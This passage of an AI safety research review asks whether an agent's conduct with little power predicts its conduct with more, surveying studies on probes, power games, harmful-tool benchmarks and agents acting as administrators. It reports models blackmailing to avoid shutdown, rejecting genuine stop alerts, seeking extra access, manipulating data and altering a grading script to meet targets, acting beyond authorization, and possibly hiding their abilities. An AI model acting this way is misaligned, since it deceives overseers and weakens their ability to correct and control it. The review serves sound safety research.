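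For example, suppose a probe for planned violations detects 90 percent of them at low power and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of honest orders. At high power the agent plans violations in 5 percent of orders, but it represents them differently, and the probe now detects only 20 percent. It raises an alarm in

0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0195

or 1.95 percent of orders. If the company corrects this figure using the old detection rates, it will estimate that the agent plans violations in (0.0195 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01), or about 1.1 percent, of orders. The probe has failed in the very setting where the company wanted to replace behavioral evidence.

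Failures of this sort are common. Joshi and colleagues cite probes that classify accurately even though steering along the same direction doesn't reliably change behavior, and internal circuits that were identified on one set of prompts but proved brittle on others. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied steering in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions about behavior and personality. Steering worked on average for many behaviors, but its effect varied from case to case and could be the opposite of the one intended. It was more reliable when examples with and without the behavior were well separated in the model's internal representations. Braun also cites earlier findings that steering often fails when the prompts differ from those used to develop it. The company could measure this separation in advance, but only for situations it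 can show the model.

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in a later *Circuits Updates*, report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether steering it will change behavior. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a tool that reads out the concepts a model is using partway through its computation. The original tool weighted every position in the text equally, and some positions added a lot of noise. They recovered the model's intermediate steps more reliably by fitting the tool separately to groups of similar internal states and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings. The quality of such a tool can therefore depend heavily on the states used to fit it, and a tool fitted at low power would not have been fitted to states that arise only at high power.

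Joshi and colleagues compare the general difficulty to telling apart two iron filings, one magnetized and one not. They look and weigh the same, but a nearby magnet reveals the difference. If part of the agent's network becomes active only when it has real power, tests without power may not reveal what that part does. A convincing simulation of power might reveal it, as the magnet does for the filings, provided the agent doesn't recognize the simulation.

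Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates more on practical uses than on a complete account of a model's mechanisms. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced a focus on work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). One of Lindsey's reasons is that models' outputs and written reasoning may reveal less as more of their thinking happens internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough as a primary line of defense.

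Even so, these tools could give the company a reason not to proceed. If researchers found that the agent represented the accountant's absence as an opportunity and then planned to use it, the company could take that seriously even if the probe were imperfect. Finding no such plan would be much weaker evidence that the agent is safe. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little."

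## Experiments that give models more options or authority in simulation

The company could learn more about its agent by watching it use more power in a simulation, without risking the money. Researchers have run many such simulations since 2025. They change some aspect of power, such as an agent's options, the stakes or the oversight it expects, but often change something else at the same time. How much they can learn from a result about the effect of power depends on what they held fixed.

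### Removing a limit on what an agent can take

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, changed an agent's options without changing how it earns points. Four copies of one model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round they take money out, and whatever they leave doubles, up to $120. If they leave less than $12, the pool collapses. An agent that takes z dollars earns

z/3 + (amount left in the pool)/4

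Borah compared four versions of the game. In the first, the agents are equals who choose at the same time and can take at most $30 each. In the second, one is a "boss" who has the same limit but sees what the others took before choosing. In the third, a "king" also chooses last but can take everything that is left. In the fourth, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and may lie about it.

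The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds, out of five runs per version.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5's behavior with a boss would have been a poor guide to its behavior with a king, although the two setups differed only in the name of the role and whether it had a limit. Taking everything wasn't profitable beyond a single round. Suppose the other three agents take $15 each and leave $75. A king who takes all $75 earns 25 points and destroys the pool. A king who takes $15 earns 5 + 60/4 = 20 points, and the pool returns to $120 for the next round.

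The king may not be the only cause of the collapses. Borah attributes them mainly to the dominant agent, because across eleven models the pool failed sooner where that agent took a larger share. But GPT-5's kings took an average of 37.5 percent of what the others left, and its bosses took 37.3 percent. So either the other agents took more when they faced a king, or the king's takings were less evenly spread over the rounds. There were also only five runs per version, with the models' randomness set to its minimum.

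In the runs that GPT-4o and o3 completed under a king, the king took little at first and a large share in the last round, when there was no future pool to protect. An observer who had seen only the early rounds would have expected the king to take little in the last round too.

*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) places agents in government roles under three regimes that distribute and oversee authority differently. Its analysis of 28,112 transcript segments suggests that rule-breaking may depend more on the institutions around a model than on the model itself. If so, a developer can't attribute a model's good record under one set of institutions to the model alone.

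### Titles and enacted power

A model told that it is a king might act differently because of the title alone. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a title from the effect of power, though the power in their experiment belonged to someone other than the tested model. The tested model reviewed a technical incident, and a colleague wrongly told it that an outside vendor was to blame. The model could open records showing that the cause was internal.

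In the main study, ten models went through 480 such episodes. They publicly blamed the vendor 20 percent of the time when the claim came from a vice president who controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance rating, and 1.7 percent when it came from an intern. The models rarely published anything they privately disbelieved. They opened fewer records when the colleague was powerful, and all 42 reviewers that opened none reached the wrong conclusion.

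Since the vice president had both a title and power, Ma and colleagues ran another 48 episodes that varied them separately. The reviewers made these errors:

| Colleague's title | Has power over the reviewer | Has no power over the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Vice president | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Engineer | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Power raised the error rate by 25 percentage points regardless of the colleague's title. Reviewers made slightly fewer errors when the colleague was a vice president, a difference of two episodes in 24. On average, the title did not affect whether they checked the evidence.

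The sample is very small. In the matched pairs of episodes, the model was right without power and wrong with it seven times, and the reverse happened once. If power had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7 percent of the time. Ma and colleagues also chose two of the three models for their sensitivity in the main study, so the 25-point difference isn't an estimate for models in general. The third model, GPT-5.6 Terra, made no errors, but it had only 16 episodes, and that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to 17 percent.

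The experiment doesn't show what a model does with power of its own. This limitation matters more to the company if another AI reviews the purchasing agent's orders. If the purchasing agent gained control over that reviewer's workload or ratings, the reviewer might check less carefully, which could weaken oversight even if the purchasing agent never tried to evade it.

Titles may still have small effects that 48 episodes couldn't detect. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave six models roles such as school principal and teacher. GPT-5 complied with 7.4 percent of unsafe requests from a higher-status speaker and 5.2 percent from a lower-status one. Across the six models, the gap in compliance was 2 to 4 points, and higher-status speakers were also 2 to 6 points more likely to persuade their partner.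 Only the role descriptions changed, so neither speaker gained any means of rewarding or punishing the other.

### Larger amounts of money

In a *dictator game*, one player decides how to split a sum of money and the other has to accept. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models in this game with different amounts and units. It also varied the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before its task), and some of the longer prompts made several models more generous. The dictator always had complete authority, so none of these changes gave it more power over the other player.

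Most models usually split the money equally. DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an equal split at every amount. Gemini 2.0 Flash became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people tend to become less generous. It was also far more generous when the currency was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin." The smoothness assumption limits how much behavior can change between similar situations. This result is a problem for that assumption because the two situations differed only in how the currency was written.

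The equal splits are only mildly reassuring about the €50 million budget. The models were older, the money was imaginary, and they lost nothing by giving it away. The company's agent could also have a use for a real budget that it doesn't have for an imaginary $10.

### Dangerous tools under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, gives models tools that they should refuse to use. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and "self-proliferation," which includes a model copying itself and acquiring resources. Each scenario comes with six kinds of pressure, making 5,874 tasks.

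Every task gives the model a safe tool and a harmful tool for the same goal. Its instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, and the model learns that the fault lies in the software behind the tool, not in how the model used it. The model can keep trying, give up or use the harmful tool. All the tools are simulated, so nothing dangerous happens.

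If the model doesn't use the harmful tool, it receives up to twelve increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior people. The messages apply one of these kinds of pressure:

- **Time:** the deadline approaches.
- **Money:** the organization's losses grow.
- **Resources:** the model has less computing power or less reliable data.
- **Self-preservation:** the operators may restrict or replace the model.
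- **Power-seeking:** the model will gain influence and access to information if it finishes the task.
- **Evaluation awareness:** fewer people review the model's actions, and the chance of getting caught falls.

The score is the percentage of tasks in which the model uses the harmful tool at any point. Sehwag and colleagues also repeated the tests after giving the harmful tool a harmless name. For example, they changed "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode" but kept the same function and warnings.

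| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

The effect of a tool's name is the most troubling result for anyone who wants to use a model's safety record to predict its behavior in a new setting. Newly granted powers often have bland technical names, and o4-mini was almost four times as likely to misuse a tool with such a name.

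The effect of pressure is harder to interpret, because a model under full pressure also gets more chances to fail. Without pressure it goes through one stage of up to 12 turns, and with pressure it goes through up to 13 stages. If o3's chance of using the harmful tool stayed at 2.2 percent in each stage, independent of the other stages, its score would reach 25 percent. Its actual score was 10.5 percent, so the increase doesn't show that pressure made o3 more likely to misbehave at any given moment. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, the same calculation gives 39 percent, only about half its actual score. Many models also used the harmful tool immediately after a message arrived and cited the pressure as a reason, so the messages probably had some effect. A better comparison would replace the pressure messages with twelve neutral reminders.

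More importantly for the question of power, Sehwag and colleagues made the harmful tool available in every condition and varied the incentives to use it. The "power-seeking" messages only promised the model power as a reward. The messages about weaker oversight are closest to the company's proposal, but each one also came from a more senior person and followed more failures of the safe tool.

### Newer models with working access

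Developers have since replaced all of the models in PropensityBench. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, as administrators of an isolated Linux computer. The models' commands really ran, and each task had a legitimate solution. The researchers looked for actions that gave a model more access or resources than it needed, such as adding its own login key while configuring a server.

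Access stayed the same throughout. What varied was whether the model faced shutdown for poor results and whether its instructions said that someone would review its work for shortcuts. An AI judge flagged the following shares of tasks, 700 in each condition:

| | No notice of review | Notice of review |
|---|---|---|
| No threat of shutdown | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Threat of shutdown | 1.0% | 2.1% |

These percentages represent between 7 and 15 tasks each, so the experiment could have missed modest effects.

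Azarm and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 79 percent in PropensityBench. In *SysAdmin* its rate was 5.6 percent, and some of that came from confusion, as when it started the next task in the queue without instructions. The two studies count different things, but the gap still suggests that neither number should be treated as the model's general tendency to misuse power. One likely reason for the gap is that the safe route worked in *SysAdmin* but always failed in PropensityBench. The rate of power-seeking also varied within *SysAdmin*, from 1 percent when models finished a task within five turns to 8.7 percent when they needed 16 to 20.

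The models were less willing to stop. Sometimes a security alert told them to abandon their work and included a verification code from their original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs. Claude argued that the alert could be an attack because it arrived as an ordinary user message. That worry is understandable, but an agent with broad access is hard to correct if it doubts genuine orders to stop, whatever its motives.

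More recent models also exceed their authority in everyday work. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that agents did something the user hadn't authorized in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 14 percent of runs with two of the software frameworks that connect a model to its tools, and in 18.9 percent with a third. If a company switches frameworks when it expands an agent's role, both changes may therefore affect the agent's behavior.

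### What a simulated grant of power can establish

Some studies ask a model what it would do with power instead of simulating it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* argues that the answers don't necessarily predict how an agent built on the same model will act. In one example, a question tells the model that its developers will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent would instead see messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy, an announcement of the new version and a list of files. It would have to notice on its own that it could copy itself, then carry out many steps, reacting to the results of each. The paper acknowledges that the evidence is preliminary and the question is still open.

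Two of the simulations support its argument. Sehwag and colleagues asked models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, and the models answered "no" more than 99 percent of the time. Under pressure, they used the tools in 46.9 percent of tasks. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 of Borah's test questions, but its groups emptied the pool almost at once under a king. Knowing a rule isn't the same as predicting that one will follow it, but a questionnaire would have given a misleadingly favorable picture in both cases. Dictator games have the same weakness, since the model only has to name a split.

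Letting a model act is better, but the result still depends on whether the model believes the situation is real, and current models often recognize tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of simulated runs and believes its new power is real in a share b of them. Its rate of misbehavior in the runs it believes could be as high as 2/b percent, which is 4 percent if it believes half of them and 20 percent if it believes one in ten. Disbelief can also increase misbehavior in the test, since a model that takes PropensityBench for a puzzle may use the harmful tool because it is the only one that works.

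A simulated tool also gives a model an option without the ability that normally goes with it. The harmful tools in PropensityBench need no inputs and always succeed, so the model never has to plan an attack or judge whether it would work. Sehwag and colleagues want to know what a model would do if it had dangerous capabilities, but their scores measure how the existing model behaves with a new tool. A model that could do these things unaided would probably have been trained further, which puts selection nodes on both its ability and its decisions. The scores were almost unrelated to general capability (a correlation of about 0.10), but with only a dozen models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6.

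To avoid confusing pressure with power, researchers have to vary them separately, as Ma and colleagues did with title and power. The company could show its agent the same simulated orders with a budget of €500 or €50 million, and with a relaxed or an urgent deadline, while making sure that the honest route always works. Suppose the agent breaks the rules at these rates:

| | Relaxed deadline | Urgent deadline |
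|---|---|---|
| €500 budget | 1% | 6% |
| €50 million budget | 2% | 7% |

A study that compared only the small, relaxed case with the large, urgent one would find an increase of 6 points and might attribute it to the budget, which accounts for only 1 point. Researchers could also follow a single agent as its authority changes. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adds managers and elections to a game in which agents decide how much to contribute to a common fund. In such a game, researchers could compare an agent's behavior before and after the others elect it.

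## Experiments on whether behavior carries over to new settings

Giving a model simulated power changes its situation in important ways, but a simpler experiment changes only the wording. If that alone changes the model's behavior, there is less reason to expect the behavior to stay the same when the model gains power.

In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans divide everything a model reads about a decision into v, the features that affect payoffs, and z, all the rest, such as names and tone. A model's behavior is *portable* if z makes no difference:

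d(a | v, z) = d(a | v, z′) for every v, z and z′

They assume that for each v, exactly one way of acting (possibly a random mixture) is best for the person the model serves. A model that acts differently on two descriptions of the same decision must therefore act suboptimally on at least one. The converse doesn't hold, since an agent that pads every order, however it is worded, is perfectly portable but still acts suboptimally.

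### Seven games in forty wordings

For each of seven games, Dong and colleagues wrote 40 descriptions with the same payoff rules and recorded the choices of four language models at many payoff amounts. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's choice from v, once on a set of source descriptions and once on the target description. If behavior is portable, the two versions should predict new choices under the target description equally well.

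Let P be the distribution of pairs (predicted choice, actual choice) in the target when the source formula makes the predictions, and Q the same for the target formula. The *total variation distance* between them is

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]|

where f can be any way of scoring such pairs from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.35 means that no such score can differ by more than 0.35 on average between the two formulas.

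| Game | What the model chooses | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery choice | Which gamble to take | 0.052 |
| Beauty contest | A number, based on what others will guess | about 0.20 |
| Normal form | A move, given a table of payoffs | about 0.20 |
| Public goods | How much to give to a common fund | 0.464 |
| Ultimatum | How to split money if the other player can refuse | 0.480 |
| Dictator | How to split money if the other player can't refuse | 0.525 |
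| Trust | How much to hand to a partner who may return some | 0.525 |

The overall average was 0.349, which is not the share of predictions that were wrong. The measure ignores how far apart two predictions are, so a difference between predicted gifts of €40 and €45 can count as much as one between €0 and €100. The pattern across games is more informative. Wording mattered little when the task was plainly numerical and a great deal when it brought fairness or trust to mind.

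The averages for individual models ranged from 0.308 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.437 for Gemma-3-12B. Llama-3.1-70B, almost nine times the size of the 8B model, did no better, at 0.328. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the overall average from 0.373 to 0.326 but raised the ultimatum game average by 0.093. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, scored between 0.049 and 0.129, but it was tested only on the three games where the other models also did fairly well, not on the four social games.

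These are small or old models, and the money was again imaginary, but newer agents show something similar on a more serious matter. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 tasks in which breaking a rule would help them meet a performance target. In two nearly identical tasks, the models had to check whether experimental data passed a statistical threshold and write a report. They manipulated the data in 66.7 percent of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in only 4.5 percent when preparing a grant renewal.

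If the purchasing agent failed a portability test, the company would have good reason to worry. If the agent's honesty depends on an order's format, the company can't predict its behavior even on small orders without knowing the format, and a new role will bring many new formats. Passing would reassure the company much less than failing should worry it, because the payoffs will change too. An agent that pads only orders above €1 million would pass every portability test run on small orders.

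### Different software around the same model

A larger role usually also comes with new instructions, tools and memory, which developers call *scaffolding*. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write deployed behavior as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S the scaffolding and C the context of use. A test of M alone can determine B only if S and C stay fixed or don't affect B.

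One experiment tested four scaffolds on three models and scored 180 transcripts from 0 to 2 for how well the answers helped a user check them. A scaffold that included an explicit request for such help raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four scaffolds. Llama 4 Scout's score changed little and was highest with no special scaffold.

Adding the gain measured on Claude to GPT-4o's score would have given a prediction of 0.33 + 1.58 = 1.91. In transportability terms, the model is an effect modifier for the scaffold, meaning that the scaffold's effect depends on the model. A company therefore can't rely on another company's evidence that a safeguard works unless both use the same model. The experiment tested a helpful habit, not misconduct, and helpfulness may be easier to produce with an instruction than honesty is.

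### Which training carries over

Anthropic found a case in which good behavior did not carry over to a new role. In its tests, Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this mainly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats, which had been enough for models that mostly chatted but did not cover models that use tools and act on their own.

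They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of further training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Further training | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| About as much, with responses that also reason about ethics | about 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same | about 1% |
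| 3 million tokens of advice to *users* who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The last two kinds of training led to the same score, but the model trained on giving advice did best on a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the test had mostly improved behavior on the test itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained that way, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which the blackmail test alone would not have shown.

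The quality of the advice also mattered. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the misalignment rate was 19 percent. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, none of them aimed at the test scenarios, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

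This is the most encouraging evidence that a disposition can carry over to situations well beyond those used to teach it. But it comes from fictional dilemmas and mid-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for a related method. *Midtraining* is a stage between a model's initial training on text and its later training on tasks. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. They midtrained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the aligned action and another on the same number about AIs that choose the misaligned action. The third had no midtraining. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

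On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions scored in the expected order. On chat tests, the version trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. On tests where the model acted as an agent, average scores did not differ significantly. On one broad chat benchmark, the version trained on bad examples behaved better than the one trained on good examples. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may simply make the topic of alignment more salient.

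Anthropic's documents may have been better, since they explain a character and its reasons, while OpenAI's show an AI picking one option in a scenario. But the later training also differed. Anthropic found that the benefits of its documents lasted through reinforcement learning that itself targeted harmlessness, whereas OpenAI's later training targeted only ability. The OpenAI experiment is therefore the closer match for a company that plans to make its agent more capable, at least if the company adds no new safety training.

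### Larger and newer models

A few studies follow one behavior across models of different sizes, which is the closest anyone has come to tracking a disposition as ability grows. The best-known such behavior is *emergent misalignment*. After researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters.

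Only two of the 12 models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. Three more became misaligned in one of their two runs. Someone who had tested only models of up to 120 billion parameters would have seen an inconsistent effect and might have dismissed it. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67, but with only 13 models (counting GPT-4o), the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The problem also looks avoidable, because the affected models had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task before misalignment appeared, so developers could usually have stopped training in time.

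*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) finds a similar trend in Qwen3 models retrained repeatedly on their own answers, with the word "Excellent" supplied as a cue. Compliance with harmful requests rose by about 65 percentage points in the largest model (32 billion parameters) and fell slightly in the smallest (0.6 billion). Part of the trend arises because the small models complied more often to start with, so their compliance had less room to rise.

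Trends can also reverse. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) measures how truthfulness changes as capability rises from one model size to the next. In some families, truthfulness falls as capability rises up to a certain size, then increases, so extrapolating from the small models would predict the wrong direction for the larger ones. The turning point ranged from 0.1 to 7 billion parameters, depending on the architecture, and careful selection of training data could eliminate the initial decline.

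Li and colleagues compared nine recent models with their predecessors on the same 40 tasks. These are the four largest changes and the safest family:

| Model family | Violation rate, older version | Violation rate, newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Gemini Pro 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-Max to Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% |
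| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Rates rose in four families and fell in five, though only the increases for Grok and GPT are clearly more than noise. The old rates correlated with the new ones at about 0.8 across the nine pairs, but as forecasts they missed by 8 percentage points on average and by 23 in the worst case. That is accurate enough to tell families with low rates from those with high rates, but not for a company that needs the rate to stay below 5 percent. GPT-5.1 nearly met that standard, and its successor missed it by a wide margin.

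Model size had no consistent effect either. In 80 paired runs, the larger Qwen3.6 model behaved well 13 times when the smaller one had not, and the reverse happened once. Among OpenAI's open models, the larger one behaved worse in ten pairs and better in four, a difference that could easily be chance. One of the ten shows how ability can matter. The task was to grade students' work, with a target pass rate of 85 percent. The 20-billion-parameter model ran the grading script and reported the true rate, 71 percent. The 120-billion-parameter model read the script, found that it could change the passing grade, and lowered it until everyone passed. The smaller model may have reported the true rate only because it had not looked for a way to change it.

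The rate of a behavior can also rise and fall across successive versions of a model. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran one fictional research scenario 20 times with each of several models and counted how often the model blocked or altered the work without permission. Claude Opus 4.5 did so 8 times, Opus 4.6 13 times, Opus 4.7 twice and Opus 4.8 five times, and they told the team each time. All four models came after the improvements that Kutasov and colleagues describe, so better results on the old dilemmas had not established how the models would act in a new one. The researchers had developed the scenario partly by testing it on Opus 4.5, so a low count for another model may only mean that they didn't find the version of the scenario that would lead it to interfere.

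### Are the known failures mild?

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system learns a goal that produces the intended behavior in training but not in a new environment. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys may keep collecting keys and ignore the chests. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), the philosopher David Thorstad grants that goals will misgeneralize to some degree. But he argues that no known example comes close to the degree needed for an AI to disempower humanity, and that many examples depend on very simple systems. He adds that broader training should narrow the range of mistakes, as it does in people, and that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake.

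The claim about simple systems is weakening. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes language models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The models learned to choose answers by position instead of correctness. Being able to explain a mistake doesn't prevent it either. When Li and colleagues asked models to judge their own runs, GPT-5.5 called 14 of its 17 violations unethical, and Grok 4.20 called 46 of its 49 unethical.

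Better support for Thorstad comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They put the same questions to a model many times and split its errors into a consistent part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

The longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors became. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but no more consistent, and perhaps less, on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their method can't detect an agent that is reliably honest at low power and reliably dishonest at high power, because such an agent would make no errors in the tests to split into random and systematic parts.

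"Mild" can also refer either to how much harm a system does or to how far its disposition departs from its task. The key collector did little harm, but only because keys in a game are worth nothing. Judged by its disposition, it had abandoned its task completely. A system with few options will do little harm whether its goals are slightly or badly wrong.

It might seem that training would weed out the badly wrong goals. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show why it might not. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies. Let wᵢ be the share of policy i, rᵢ its average reward in training and R the average reward of the whole mixture. Training then pushes policy i up or down at a rate of

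wᵢ · (rᵢ − R)

Suppose a policy that is always honest makes up 60 percent of the mixture, one that is honest only when someone is checking makes up 30 percent, and a careless one makes up 10 percent. If someone always checks during training, the first two earn the same reward, however they would behave unchecked. Training eliminates the careless policy and increases the always-honest policy's lead, because it started with the larger share. If the first two policies' starting shares were swapped, the lead of the policy that is honest only when checked would grow instead.

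Researchers built small models in which improvements from training in one setting did not carry over to another. One model answered the same set of questions under two labels, A and B. Rewarding correct answers under label A raised accuracy there from 40 to 63 percent but reduced it under label B from 40 percent to zero. Another model improved on tasks dated 2025 after training on them but kept underperforming on tasks dated 2026 and 2027. Because the researchers designed the models to fail in these ways, the experiments show that such failures are possible but provide little evidence of how common they are.

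How much the mild record should reassure the company depends on how likely a badly wrong goal was to show itself by now. Suppose the company starts with a 10 percent suspicion that its agent has such a goal, and that an agent without one would never do anything worse than mild. If a badly wrong goal had a 90 percent chance of staying hidden, seeing only mild failures lowers the suspicion to about 9 percent. If it had a 50 percent chance, the suspicion falls to about 5 percent. Thorstad can fairly reply that this gives no reason to start at 10 percent, and he concludes only that the case for catastrophe remains unproven. But the company has to decide about €50 million, and it can't assume the danger is small just because it is unproven.

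## Evidence from real stakes, in deployed systems and in people

Developers and users have been letting AI agents do more, sometimes by accident, and some have published the results. People have given one another power for much longer, and economists and psychologists have tried to measure its effects.

### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low. The company's previous report had rated it "very low", as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security professionals, notes.

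METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and drew only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though METR states that this process changed none of its conclusions.

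Let t be the chance that a system attempts something catastrophic when it has an opportunity, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. The risk per opportunity is t · s, which can't exceed s. If s is 0.001, the risk is at most 0.001, even for a system that would try every time.

For the current system, this argument is better than a clean record because it assumes nothing about the system's disposition, so it holds even if the system recognizes every test. But we also learn nothing about that disposition from it. If a more capable model raises s to 0.5, the same argument allows a risk of 50 percent. In the diagram of the purchasing agent, the argument depends on the ability variable, and replacing the model puts a selection node on that variable.

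Failed attempts would be evidence about t if someone noticed them. But Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Limited ability was also part of the case a year earlier, in 2025, when Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR accepted this in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It thought Opus 4 might manage hour-long software tasks with very expensive scaffolding, but would still be far below the ability needed to pose a risk of sabotage.

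That margin has since narrowed. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning they could no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Developers have to remake the argument from limited ability for each model, and it will eventually fail if models keep improving.

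Developers also need to know what a model can do, and a model might hide this. For example, a purchasing agent might pretend to be too clumsy to falsify an invoice. Anthropic argued that pretending to be weak would rarely help a misaligned model, because people give unreliable models fewer opportunities. METR disagreed, arguing that a model could benefit from hiding its abilities while it waited for a better opportunity.

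Anthropic's report relies on both the model's limited ability and experience with earlier models. It treats misalignment that appears only in some contexts separately from misalignment that appears everywhere. It lists among its limitations that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find than expected, and that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale". Either could make behavior at low power a poor guide to behavior at high power.

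### Agents that got more access

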